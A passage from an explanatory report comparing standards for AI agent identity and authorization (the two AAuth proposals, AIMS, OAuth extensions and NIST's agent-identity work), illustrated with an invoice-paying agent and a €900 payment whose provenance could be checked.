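Some people want to go beyond combining existing standards. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares AIMS with two independently developed proposals that are both called AAuth.

Two proposals are called AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, wrote one of them. It is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which shows interest but not endorsement. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White wrote the other, which would extend OAuth. A vendor that advertises "AAuth support" could mean either one, so a buyer would have to ask which.

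An extension to OAuth wouldn't necessarily compete with AIMS, whose authorization layer already consists mostly of OAuth specifications. Rosenberg and White's proposal could in principle be added to them. The invoice agent could keep its SPIFFE ID and use its SVID to authenticate to the authorization server. The Workload Authorization Grant takes a similar approach, adding a way to get access tokens while leaving the rest of OAuth in place.

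Hardt's protocol could replace more of the authorization layer. Services would have to add support for it before agents could use it, whereas many already support OAuth. A new authorization protocol also doesn't remove the need for workload identity. The invoice agent's program would still need a key, and example.com would still have to make sure the right program received it.

Flanagan sorts the proposals by the functions an agent system needs, including intent, identity, evidence and policy. This shows why comparing them as rivals can be misleading. AIMS gives detailed advice on identity and some on evidence, through posture checks and Shared Signals. It leaves policy to the operator and the translation of intent into permissions to a planning step. A company that had already adopted AIMS could still benefit from a proposal that handled intent or policy well.

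### NIST's work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem, with a focus on deployment. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to software agents, especially AI agents. NIST published it on 5 February, a month before the first AIMS draft, and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

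The project treats workload identity as one of several options. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the standards NIST was considering, including SPIFFE and SPIRE, OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol. Two others on the list correspond to gaps in AIMS. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across services, so it could help with deprovisioning. Next Generation Access Control is a standard for expressing and enforcing access policies. SCIM already handles cases close to that of a long-lived invoice agent with accounts at several companies, but neither standard was designed for AI agents that last 30 seconds.

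NIST has since moved from asking questions to giving advice. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. Its title uses the same phrase as the IETF's model, AIMS, but the two are separate efforts. The tenets are design guidance, so a company could apply them to a system built on AIMS, either AAuth proposal or a vendor's own product.

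The concept paper also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a company can consider this when it assesses the risk of an action. For the €900 payment, such a record could show that the account number came from an emailed invoice and not from example.com's supplier records, and the payments tool could then refuse the payment. Keeping the record accurate would be hard, because a model mixes everything in its context and its output doesn't reliably show which part led to which choice. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't initially help example.com decide whether to accept a stranger's billing agent.
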